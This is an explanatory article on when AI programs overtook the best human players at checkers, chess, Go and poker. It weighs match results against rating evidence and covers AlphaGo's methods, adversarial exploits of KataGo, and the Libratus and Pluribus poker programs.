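# When AI Surpassed the Best Humans at Chess, Go, Poker and Other Games, and How Well It Was Predicted

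## What "superhuman" means, and why chess has more than one date

Between 1997 and 2022, artificial intelligence (AI) programs beat or matched leading human players at six well-known games. The usual dates are 1997 for chess, 2016 for Go, 2017 for two-player no-limit poker, 2019 for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and 2022 for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

These dates rest on different kinds of evidence. A program is superhuman at a game if it is stronger on average than the best human players, under stated rules and time limits. Human-level play is a lower standard, met by a program that falls within the range of skilled human players but hasn't been shown to beat the best of them. The match test dates superhuman play by the first formal match a program won against a world champion or players of that rank. The rating test dates it by the year the best program's rating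 passed the best human's. A match gives a clear date but weak evidence, because the better player can easily lose a short one. Ratings draw on thousands of games, but hardly any of those games are between the top program and the top human.

### Checkers, and what it means to solve a game

A game's solution is a mathematical result and requires no human opponent. Checkers was solved thirteen years after a program took the world title. That program, Chinook, was built by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta and played the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer and Chinook took the title, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that collects data on AI progress. Schaeffer told Wagner (2017), for *A short history of AI schooling humans at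 their own games*, that Chinook was the first program with superhuman abilities in a game that people normally play.

Six draws are evidence that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, but it never won a match against him. AI Impacts still dates superhuman checkers to 1994, though it describes the program only as close to the best player. There is some case for the date because Tinsley was much better than his nearest rival, so a program as good as he was could probably beat everyone else alive.

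In 2007 Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers, which means they found a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. No human can beat a program that plays this way. But the guarantee doesn't require the program to punish mistakes, so it could draw every game against beginners, and a world champion might well outscore it in a tournament full of weak players. Nobody has solved chess, so chess programs have to be judged by their strength relative to human players.

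### Deep Blue's six games

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in New York. It was a purpose-built machine with 512 chess chips and examined roughly 200 million positions a second. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion at standard tournament time limits.

The Elo rating system turns a score like this into an estimate of strength. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the score that the first player should expect per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

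expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.583. Turning the formula round gives the lead that would make this score the expected one:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) = 400 × log₁₀(1.4) ≈ 58 points

Kasparov's rating had just reached 2820, a personal best at the time, so the match put Deep Blue at about 2878.

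Six games give only a rough estimate of that number. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report the results in order: Deep Blue lost the first game, won the second, drew the next three and won the last. Its scores of 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.376. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.154. The 95% range, 1.96 standard errors each way, is about 0.28 to 0.88, or roughly −160 to +350 in Elo terms. The results are therefore consistent with Deep Blue being either clearly weaker than Kasparov or much stronger.

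Even this range is too narrow, because it lacks a proper correction for so small a sample and treats the games as independent, which they were not. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the second game had left a scar in his memory and spoiled his concentration for the remaining games. Ruling out equal strength would have taken about eighty games with the same mix of results.

The details of play make the margin look even thinner. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. With that half point, the match would have ended 3–3 and the estimated gap would have been zero. He missed at least one win in the fourth game, and in the sixth he made a known opening blunder on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen. When Schaeffer and Plaat asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human, they answered "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played better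 chess but failed to convert his chances. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, while a human challenger would have had to qualify, and that Deep Blue had not proved itself against other top grandmasters such as Anatoly Karpov.

Their first reason is weaker, because a rating partly measures how well a player converts good positions against a stubborn defender. The second is hard to rebut. IBM never played the ten-game rematch that Kasparov asked for. Kasparov had beaten an earlier, slower Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, so he finished ahead 6.5 to 5.5 across the two matches. The 1997 match showed that a machine could play at the champion's level and beat him over six games. That meets the match test but doesn't settle whether the machine was stronger on average.

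### The rating record

A rating test needs a long series of ratings, and the early chess ratings are poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) begins at about 800 Elo in 1957, the level of a human beginner. That figure comes from a chart in Hans Moravec's book *Robot*, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. Another chart, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950. This is hard to believe, since the first published program able to play a full game was one Alan Turing worked out on paper in 1951.

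From 1984 the data are much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament time limits and computes ratings from thousands of games. The Novag Super Constellation led the list in 1984 with a rating of 1631. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that ratings on the list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. The highest rating any human had achieved by then was Kasparov's 2851, so AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates it a year earlier, with Shredder 9.

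The rating test gives a date nine years after Deep Blue mostly because the Swedish list covers programs for ordinary computers and never included Deep Blue. Subtracting 50 points a year from 2902 gives about 2450 for the best program on an ordinary computer in 1997, some 400 points below Kasparov. There was a similar lag in the 1980s. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2000 Elo, while the Swedish list stood at 1631 in 1984 and, rising by 50 points a year, would have reached 2000 only in about 1991.

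AI Impacts has used both 1997 and 2006. It dates superhuman chess to the 1997 match in *Historic trends in chess AI*, but uses 2006 on its page about the human range, where it warns that beating Kasparov did not imply a higher rating than his. The later date fits the definition better, and games against people give it some support. Three matches between top grandmasters and programs on commercially available computers were drawn in 2002 and 2003. Programs of the same kind then won decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second time against the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

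AI Impacts also searched the Swedish ratings for sudden jumps. It fitted a straight line to the record and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new high represented. Between 1984 and 2018 it found no jump of ten years or more. The most notable was worth four years, in 2008, when SSDF moved some programs to a much faster computer, which raised the average program by 120 points, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. *A closer look at chess scalings* dismissed the jump as a quirk of the Swedish list. But Grace's data show that two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, so some of the jump was real progress in software. The finding of smooth progress applies to home programs and doesn't settle whether Deep Blue was ahead of the trend for specialised machines.

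Grace estimates that hardware accounts for perhaps half of chess programs' long improvement, though the estimate is noisy. *A closer look at chess scalings* measured how the rating of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, fell as it got less computation per move. At the speed of a 1997 home computer, it would still have played at about Kasparov's level. Programs on home computers didn't actually reach that level until about 2006, so a desktop machine of Deep Blue's day was already fast enough but lacked a good enough program.

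### How a list of programs drifts from human ratings

Rybka's 2902 and Kasparov's 2851 come from separate pools of players. Elo's formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every program on the Swedish list would not change any prediction about games between programs. Only games against humans can show how the list compares with human ratings. SSDF explained in a newsgroup post, *Q: Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*, that it had played several hundred such games in serious tournaments to set its list's level. It tied the list to Swedish national ratings and estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for players of the same strength.

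The anchor needed repeated adjustment. The Chessprogramming wiki lists six cuts between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points. In 2000 SSDF took off another 100 because the top programs were rated too high relative to humans. At 50 points a year, that correction alone moves the crossing date by two years. Rybka's rating was only 51 points above Kasparov's peak, about half the size of the correction, so the 2006 date is uncertain by at least a couple of years either way.

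Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a forum post from the year of the big cut, argued that the list also exaggerated the differences between programs. The programs all had much the same strengths, chiefly short-range tactics and prepared openings. If one program calculates everything an otherwise identical rival does and looks slightly further ahead, the extra depth helps it far more against that rival than against a human, who plays differently. On this view, the strongest programs were rated too high by human standards and the weakest too low, so a uniform cut would correct the ratings at the top of the list but make those at the bottom less accurate.

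Human ratings also change. Top players now study with chess programs, and AI Impacts suspects that Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882, set in 2014, is higher than it would have been without them.

### The case for a later date: correspondence chess

All the dates so far are for games played at tournament time limits of a few minutes a move. In correspondence chess, where players have days, humans arguably stayed ahead for longer. Each further move an engine looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must search, and Grace quotes an estimate that an engine must be six times faster to search one level deeper. Going from three minutes a move to three days gives it 1,440 times as long, which adds only about four levels. A human with three days can ignore most of the possibilities and follow the few important lines much further. The Stockfish 8 experiment also found diminishing returns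 from extra time. Doubling the computation added well over 200 points at the lowest levels tested and only 14 at the highest.

The best testimony comes from Jon Edwards, winner of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalled that the engines on sale in 1996 were too weak to have much influence on correspondence play. He also described two later wins over opponents who could use engines. In one, the engines of the day favoured castling on move 21, which led to an endgame a pawn up that was in fact drawn. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win, by a route too long for the engines to calculate. In the other, from 2017, he prepared a new twelfth move that engines had missed because at low depth it seemed to lose a piece. He says such wins became very rare once engines began to use neural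 networks in the early 2020s. Strong events now regularly end without a decisive game, and one of his wins in the world final came from an opponent's clerical error.

This shows that a skilled person could still improve on an engine's choices at slow speeds into the 2020s, but not that a person alone could beat an engine. Edwards used engines too, and he describes his 2017 discovery as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer. The rules allow this help, partly because organisers had no practical way to police it. The Washington Times (2016) quoted that year's new champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, as saying that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that comparing the best human with an engine stopped being relevant after 2005. Once everyone had an engine, correspondence chess had no group of unaided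 players left to compare. Engines probably overtook unaided humans at slow chess after Deep Blue and before 2016, but a narrower date would be a guess.

### The margin in 2026

The engines' lead has grown a great deal since Rybka. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) records that the Swedish list passed 3600 in May 2023, when the engine Lc0 entered at 3610 after 297 games. Ratings are higher on more recent lists, including CCRL's (2026) list of fast games, another short-game list in the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, and Pohl's (2026) list of longer games, which tracks Stockfish. The table compares each rating at face value with Carlsen's 2882. Its last column shows how many games the engine would play for each draw if it never lost.

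| List | Top engine shown | Rating | Lead over 2882 | Games per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 | 728 | about 34 |
| CCRL, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 910 | about 95 |
| *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3804 | 922 | about 101 |
| Pohl, November 2026 (full releases) | Stockfish 19 | 3905 | 1,023 | about 181 |

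The spread in the last column is a reason for caution about the ratings behind it. Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3776, 3792 or 3857 depending on the list, and the hardware and time limits also vary. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates everything else relative to it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he considers that engine ratings stopped being realistic as human ratings once engines became superhuman.

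At this level, even the rating gaps between engines depend on how they are tested. Graham Banks, who tests engines for CCRL, explained in the thread *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that the top engines search too deeply to beat each other from balanced openings. They draw most of their games, and their ratings are close together. Pohl uses openings chosen to prevent draws, and these favour White so heavily that White won 14,243 of his 39,000 games and Black won 41. We can't infer much from these gaps about how a grandmaster would fare.

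A handicap measures the gap more directly. The engine starts without a pawn or a knight, for example, and testers look for the handicap at which a grandmaster scores about half the points. This gives the engine's lead in pieces, without having to link two rating pools. Closer results also make the Elo formula more informative, because when a player loses nearly every game, those games show very little about the size of the gap.

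## Go: AlphaGo's matches and the trend before them

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A group of stones is removed once the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. Players have long measured gaps in strength by the number of extra stones, called handicap stones, that the weaker player starts with on the board. Amateur ranks run from about 30-kyu for a beginner up to 1-kyu, then from 1-dan to about 7-dan, and one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have their own scale from 1-dan to 9-dan. Programs needed large handicaps for decades, so there is a record of their progress from long before any could play a professional on equal terms.

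### Why chess methods failed at Go

A chess player has about 35 legal moves a turn and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Chess programs limit their search by stopping after some number of moves and scoring the position reached, and counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate. In Go all the stones are alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive, which may stay unclear for dozens of moves. Researchers had thought a good scoring rule for Go was out of reach, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Faster processors therefore did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, while chess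 programs used them to search deeper.

Monte Carlo tree search, which spread after a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, doesn't need a rule for scoring unfinished positions. The program plays a fast game from the current position to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and records who won, which is easy to determine once the game is finished. After thousands of these playouts, each possible move has an average result. The program spends more playouts on moves with better averages and explores them more deeply, but it gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, so that a few unlucky playouts don't rule out a good one. Many processors can share the playouts, so extra hardware became useful again.

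### The handicap record before AlphaGo

computer-go.info turns games against people into estimates of a program's rank. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave 11 stones to HandTalk, then the leading program. One of them won and two lost. The site counts the trainees as amateur 6-dan and treats a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½, so they gave away 10½ ranks. Counting down 10½ ranks from 6-dan ends halfway between 5-kyu and 6-kyu, and the site calls this 6-kyu.

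The conversion assumes that a stone is worth the same at every level and that one amateur rank equals one stone. It sets professional ranks a third of a stone apart, with a professional 1-dan at 6⅓ on the amateur scale and a professional 9-dan at 9. It also treats ranks from different countries and servers as equivalent and does not adjust for differences in hardware, which ranged from two-core laptops to large clusters.

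An opponent's familiarity with a program can greatly lower the estimate of its strength. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5-kyu, beat HandTalk after giving it 17 stones. The same arithmetic would put the program between 21-kyu and 22-kyu, about 16 ranks below the 1997 estimate. Gailly may have faced a weaker commercial version, but according to computer-go.info, it mattered more that he had spent many games learning the program's weaknesses.

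The table applies the site's conversion to some of the best results by leading programs.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Implied rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainees, 6-dan (won two of three) | 11 stones | 6-kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional 8-dan | 9 stones | about 1-kyu |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9-dan | 4 stones | 5½-dan |
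| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, professional 9-dan | 4 stones | 5½-dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, professional 9-dan | 4 stones | 5½-dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, professional 9-dan (won four of five) | none | 9-dan or higher |

Progress came in bursts. In 1998, 1999 and 2000, three different programs played the trainees with a nine-stone handicap and lost all nine games. Monte Carlo programs then improved by more than five stones between 2008 and 2012. After that, the handicap programs needed to win stopped falling. Zen beat Takemiya with four stones in 2012, and Crazy Stone beat Yoda with four in 2014. In March 2015 Crazy Stone lost to Cho with three stones.

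### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, kept Monte Carlo tree search and guided it with neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Its policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained this network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The trained network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. DeepMind then improved a copy of it through self-play. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 playouts a move.

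The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which gave AlphaGo the scoring rule that earlier Go programs had lacked. An early version trained on human games mostly memorised their results, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one outcome. DeepMind solved this by training the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. A single estimate from the network was then almost as accurate as averaging many playouts by the self-play policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

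The search combines both networks. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries likely moves early, and a move's bonus shrinks as it is tried more often. When the search reaches a new position, it scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. In its first match against a professional, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

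### The matches, and why AI Impacts prefers 2017

Silver and colleagues first tested AlphaGo against other programs. Running on one machine with about five seconds a move, it won 494 of 495 games. It also won 77% of the games in which it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap.

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan and the European champion. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five faster informal games, of which Fan won two. The players had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, but all ten games are evidence of AlphaGo's strength. The combined score of 8–2 corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. DeepMind used Fan's rating of 2908 to place its programs on the human rating scale, so the comparison depends on ten games against one player.

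AlphaGo met the match test in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, a world champion, 4–1. Each side had two hours plus three one-minute overtime periods. Lee won the fourth game after his 78th move led AlphaGo to play badly. As with Deep Blue's win, the score alone is weak evidence about who was stronger on average. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games.

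The evidence was much better a year later. A new version of AlphaGo won 60 online games without a loss, according to the Chinese newspaper article *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026). In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) explains why AI Impacts dates superhuman Go to 2017. She accepts that AlphaGo's three wins against Ke in May don't prove it was stronger than him, and relies instead on a version DeepMind announced that October, which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. She infers that the October version would win more than half its games against Ke if the May version could win more than 11%.

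In Elo terms, 89 wins in 100 is a lead of about 363 points, so the October version would be at least Ke's equal unless the May version was more than 363 points below him. That is very unlikely, because the May version won three in a row against Ke, and a player who wins 11% of games has about a one in 750 chance of doing so. The weak point is the assumption that a lead over an earlier version carries over in full to a human. Tomic argued, in criticizing the Swedish chess list, that games between similar programs exaggerate differences in strength. But even if only half the lead carried over, the October version would equal Ke if the May version could win 26% of its games against him, and a player weaker than that would win three in a row less than 2% of the time. The argument for 2017 is therefore strong, and AlphaGo may have been stronger than any human in 2016 too.

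### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AlphaGo's win over Lee put it at least 3½ stones above the best results of 2012–2015. Whether that counts as a trend break depends on where the trend starts. In the table, programs gained about 0.7 stones a year from 1997 to 2012, so the jump equaled about five years of progress at that rate, and most of it came within a year. But counted from Zen's win in March 2012, the gain was 3½ stones in four years, or 0.9 a year, which is only a little faster than the long-run rate and slower than the 1.5 stones a year of 2008–2012. The true gain may have been larger, because this method can't place a program above the strongest human it has beaten.

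Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that AlphaGo broke the trend with very little new technique. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that almost everything in AlphaGo had precursors, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". In his view, an earlier system might have had 19 of the 20 necessary ideas without having 95% of the ability. Some people have cited AlphaGo as evidence that AI as a whole will improve suddenly.

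Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued before the Lee match that AlphaGo's jump looked smaller once you allowed for resources. Its largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. No earlier Go team had reported using nearly as much computing power. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its program, darkforest. Rival programs were also improving fast as their developers added neural networks. Darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan on KGS in January 2016.

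DeepMind's ratings give each of them some support. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1929 without GPUs, and AlphaGo at 2181 with one GPU, 2890 with eight and 3168 with 280. Going from eight GPUs to 280 therefore accounts for only 278 of the 1,239 points between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo, so the cluster can't be the main explanation. A single machine with eight GPUs was already 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about four amateur ranks at DeepMind's estimate of 230 points a rank. But going from one GPU to eight added 709 points, which is strong evidence that hardware mattered. The comparison is rough, because the tests of different hardware allowed two seconds a move and the tournament with Crazy Stone allowed five.

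The networks were just as necessary. When DeepMind removed both, AlphaGo's rating on the same machine fell to 1457, well below Crazy Stone's. AlphaGo used the GPUs only to run the networks, so the gain can't sensibly be divided between hardware and technique.

Yudkowsky and Brundage are also partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky is talking about the best program's strength over time, and Brundage about strength for a given amount of computing power, data and effort. Three measurements would help to separate their views:

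- **Equal hardware.** Testers could run AlphaGo, Crazy Stone and Zen on the same machines, at several sizes and with equal thinking time. If the gap mostly closed, Brundage would be right about the cause.
- **DeepMind's internal versions.** Issawiki asks how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. A steady climb as the team added computing power would favour Brundage, while a leap after one change of design would favour Yudkowsky.
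- **Rivals before publication.** Ratings from before January 2016, when DeepMind published its method, would show how fast others were improving without its help.

Later results can't replace that last measurement, because by then rivals could copy AlphaGo, and they caught up quickly. Later in 2016, Zen won one of three games against Cho Chikun without a handicap. In July 2017, Zen and another program, CGI, each beat the 9-dan Chou Chun-Hsun 2–0. AlphaGo abruptly ended a three-year standstill, but it's much less clear that Go programs in 2016 were far ahead of where they would have been if progress had continued at its 1997–2012 rate.

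### KataGo, and superhuman programs that lose

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so more recent tests mostly use KataGo, a free program that also learns by self-play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it three times with two handicap stones, a head start worth about 17 points. He lost the first game and won the second by 4½ points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the third by 11½ points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). In the second game, Shin used a large, well-studied opening sequence to shrink the open part of the board.

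These games suggest that KataGo's lead over the best human is no more than about two stones, but the conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, while KataGo ran on four gaming graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. With only three games, luck could also have had a large effect on the result.

Players far weaker than Shin have beaten KataGo without a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped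 it.

The second attack, called cyclic, was much harder to stop. The attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human. It still lost 72% of 50 games when searching ten million positions a move.

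The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of Elo ratings can describe all these results. Grace's argument for 2017 depends on there being no such loop among the two AlphaGo versions and Ke Jie. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary play because neither version had trained specifically to exploit the other.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving it nine stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo is still superhuman, in the sense used for chess, against opponents who play normally, but not against someone who knows the attack.

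KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but the researchers trained new attackers. Tseng, McLean and colleagues also tried two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design originally made for images. The table gives the results of cyclic attacks, including two from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Each defended version faced an attacker trained or retrained to beat it.

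| Version under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | *Adversarial policies in Go* |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Adversarial policies in Go* |
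| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks take more computation and succeed less often, but none prevented new ones. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when it searched 512 positions a move, but worked less well against deeper search. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the weakness isn't specific to one type of network. Self-play is a likelier cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to defend a ring.

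In August 2026 Ke Jie said on a livestream that he could now beat the best programs by playing deliberately foolish, messy moves, and that people had won this way even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him calling this a bug in the programs, not a win on strength. He gave no match record, so this is weaker evidence than the researchers' win rates. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known the trick. Nobody can test that now, but people have used cyclic attacks to beat several other programs of AlphaGo's type, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

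## Poker, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy: how each system was tested

A short match is weak evidence of who is stronger in chess or Go, and almost none in poker, where luck with the cards can let a beginner beat a champion for an evening. Because information is hidden, players also have to vary their actions so that opponents can't read them, and an opponent may need thousands of hands to find a flaw in the pattern. A program can therefore win a short match with a strategy that would lose a longer one. With more than two players, each result also depends on how the others treat one another. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that one bad player at the table can make a mediocre player look good.

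### Luck and win rates in poker

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and everyone shares up to five cards on the table. A hand has up to four rounds of betting, and in the no-limit form a player may bet all their chips at any point. One player has to put in a fixed bet, the big blind, before seeing any cards. Researchers state win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, so 10 mbb per hand is one big blind per hundred hands.

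The match that made two-player poker a milestone shows how much luck affects results. In January 2017 Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program, beat four professionals by 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand over 120,000 hands. The p-value was 0.0002, so luck would produce a margin that large between equal players about once in 5,000 matches. The margin was therefore about 3.6 standard errors above zero, which makes the standard error about 40 mbb. Multiplying that by the square root of 120,000 gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds for a single hand. Over 100 hands the standard error would be about 1,400 mbb a hand, nearly ten times Libratus's edge.

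Testers can remove some of this luck. In duplicate scoring, two human partners play the same deals against the program with the cards reversed, so a strong hand that goes to the program at one table goes to the human at the other. A method called AIVAT instead estimates how much each new card helped the program and subtracts that amount from its results. The estimates average zero over all the cards that could have come, so the correction favours neither side. AIVAT also lets testers who know the program's strategy average over all the hands it might have had. This works because, as *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains, the humans couldn't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever it held. According to *AIVAT* (2016), the method cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs only about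 a tenth as many hands.

### From Claudico to Libratus

Professionals first played a program at two-player no-limit hold'em in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Ganzfried (2015), who built the program, Claudico, with Brown and Sandholm, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. Four specialists played 80,000 hands against Claudico with duplicate scoring, and it lost by more than 90 mbb a hand. If those hands varied as much as Libratus's, the standard error was about 50 mbb. This is consistent with *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), which describes the loss as on the very edge of statistical significance. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalled that people had taken the result as a sign that programs were far from threatening the best players.

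Libratus won its match twenty months later. Two of its four opponents, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had also played Claudico. The match lasted 20 days, and the professionals shared $200,000, mostly according to their results. Libratus beat each of them, which meets the match test. The evidence that it was better than these four on average is also much stronger than the evidence from Deep Blue's six games. DeepStack, a similar program from another group, also beat professionals at about this time, but they didn't specialize in the two-player game.

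Libratus couldn't use the search methods of chess or Go programs, because hidden information prevents a player from analysing a position on its own. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a simple game in which Ann sees how a coin lands and Bob doesn't. Ann can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can make Bob guess, paying him $1 if he is right and collecting $1 if he is wrong. If Bob always guesses heads, Ann sells on heads, makes him guess on tails, and averages $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and averages $0.25.

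Bob does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. If Ann makes him guess, she then gains an average of $0.50 when the coin is heads and loses an average of $0.50 when it is tails. She would get the same by selling, so her overall average is zero. If the two selling prices were swapped, Bob should guess heads three-quarters of the time, so how often he should guess heads depends on the value of an option that Ann has already turned down.

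Libratus therefore started with a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so Brown and Sandholm shrank the game by allowing only certain bet sizes and treating similar hands as identical. Libratus then played simulated hands of this smaller game against itself. After each hand, it compared what the available actions would have earned with what its current strategy earned, and added each difference to a running total called that action's regret. In later hands it chose actions with higher regret more often. In this kind of self-play, the average strategy over all the hands moves toward a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

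From the third betting round on, Libratus searched for a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, using the actual bets and cards. In this calculation, the opponent could, with each hand she might hold, either play on or take the amount that hand was worth under the blueprint. The new strategy therefore had to avoid giving her a reason to play on with some hands and not others, the kind of imbalance Ann exploits when Bob always guesses heads. Using the blueprint alone, Libratus lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by 8 mbb a hand, which was within the margin of error. With the search, it won by 63 mbb a hand.

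Libratus also improved during the match. Each night it worked out replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its blueprint lacked. The professionals had 20 days to look for weaknesses, but by the next morning Libratus had fixed some of those they found.

### Pluribus and the six-player game

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Facebook AI (2019), which built the six-player program Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but the players can be evenly spaced in infinitely many ways. If each player works out one of these separately, they probably won't end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI therefore set Pluribus the practical goal of beating elite professionals in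 the long run.

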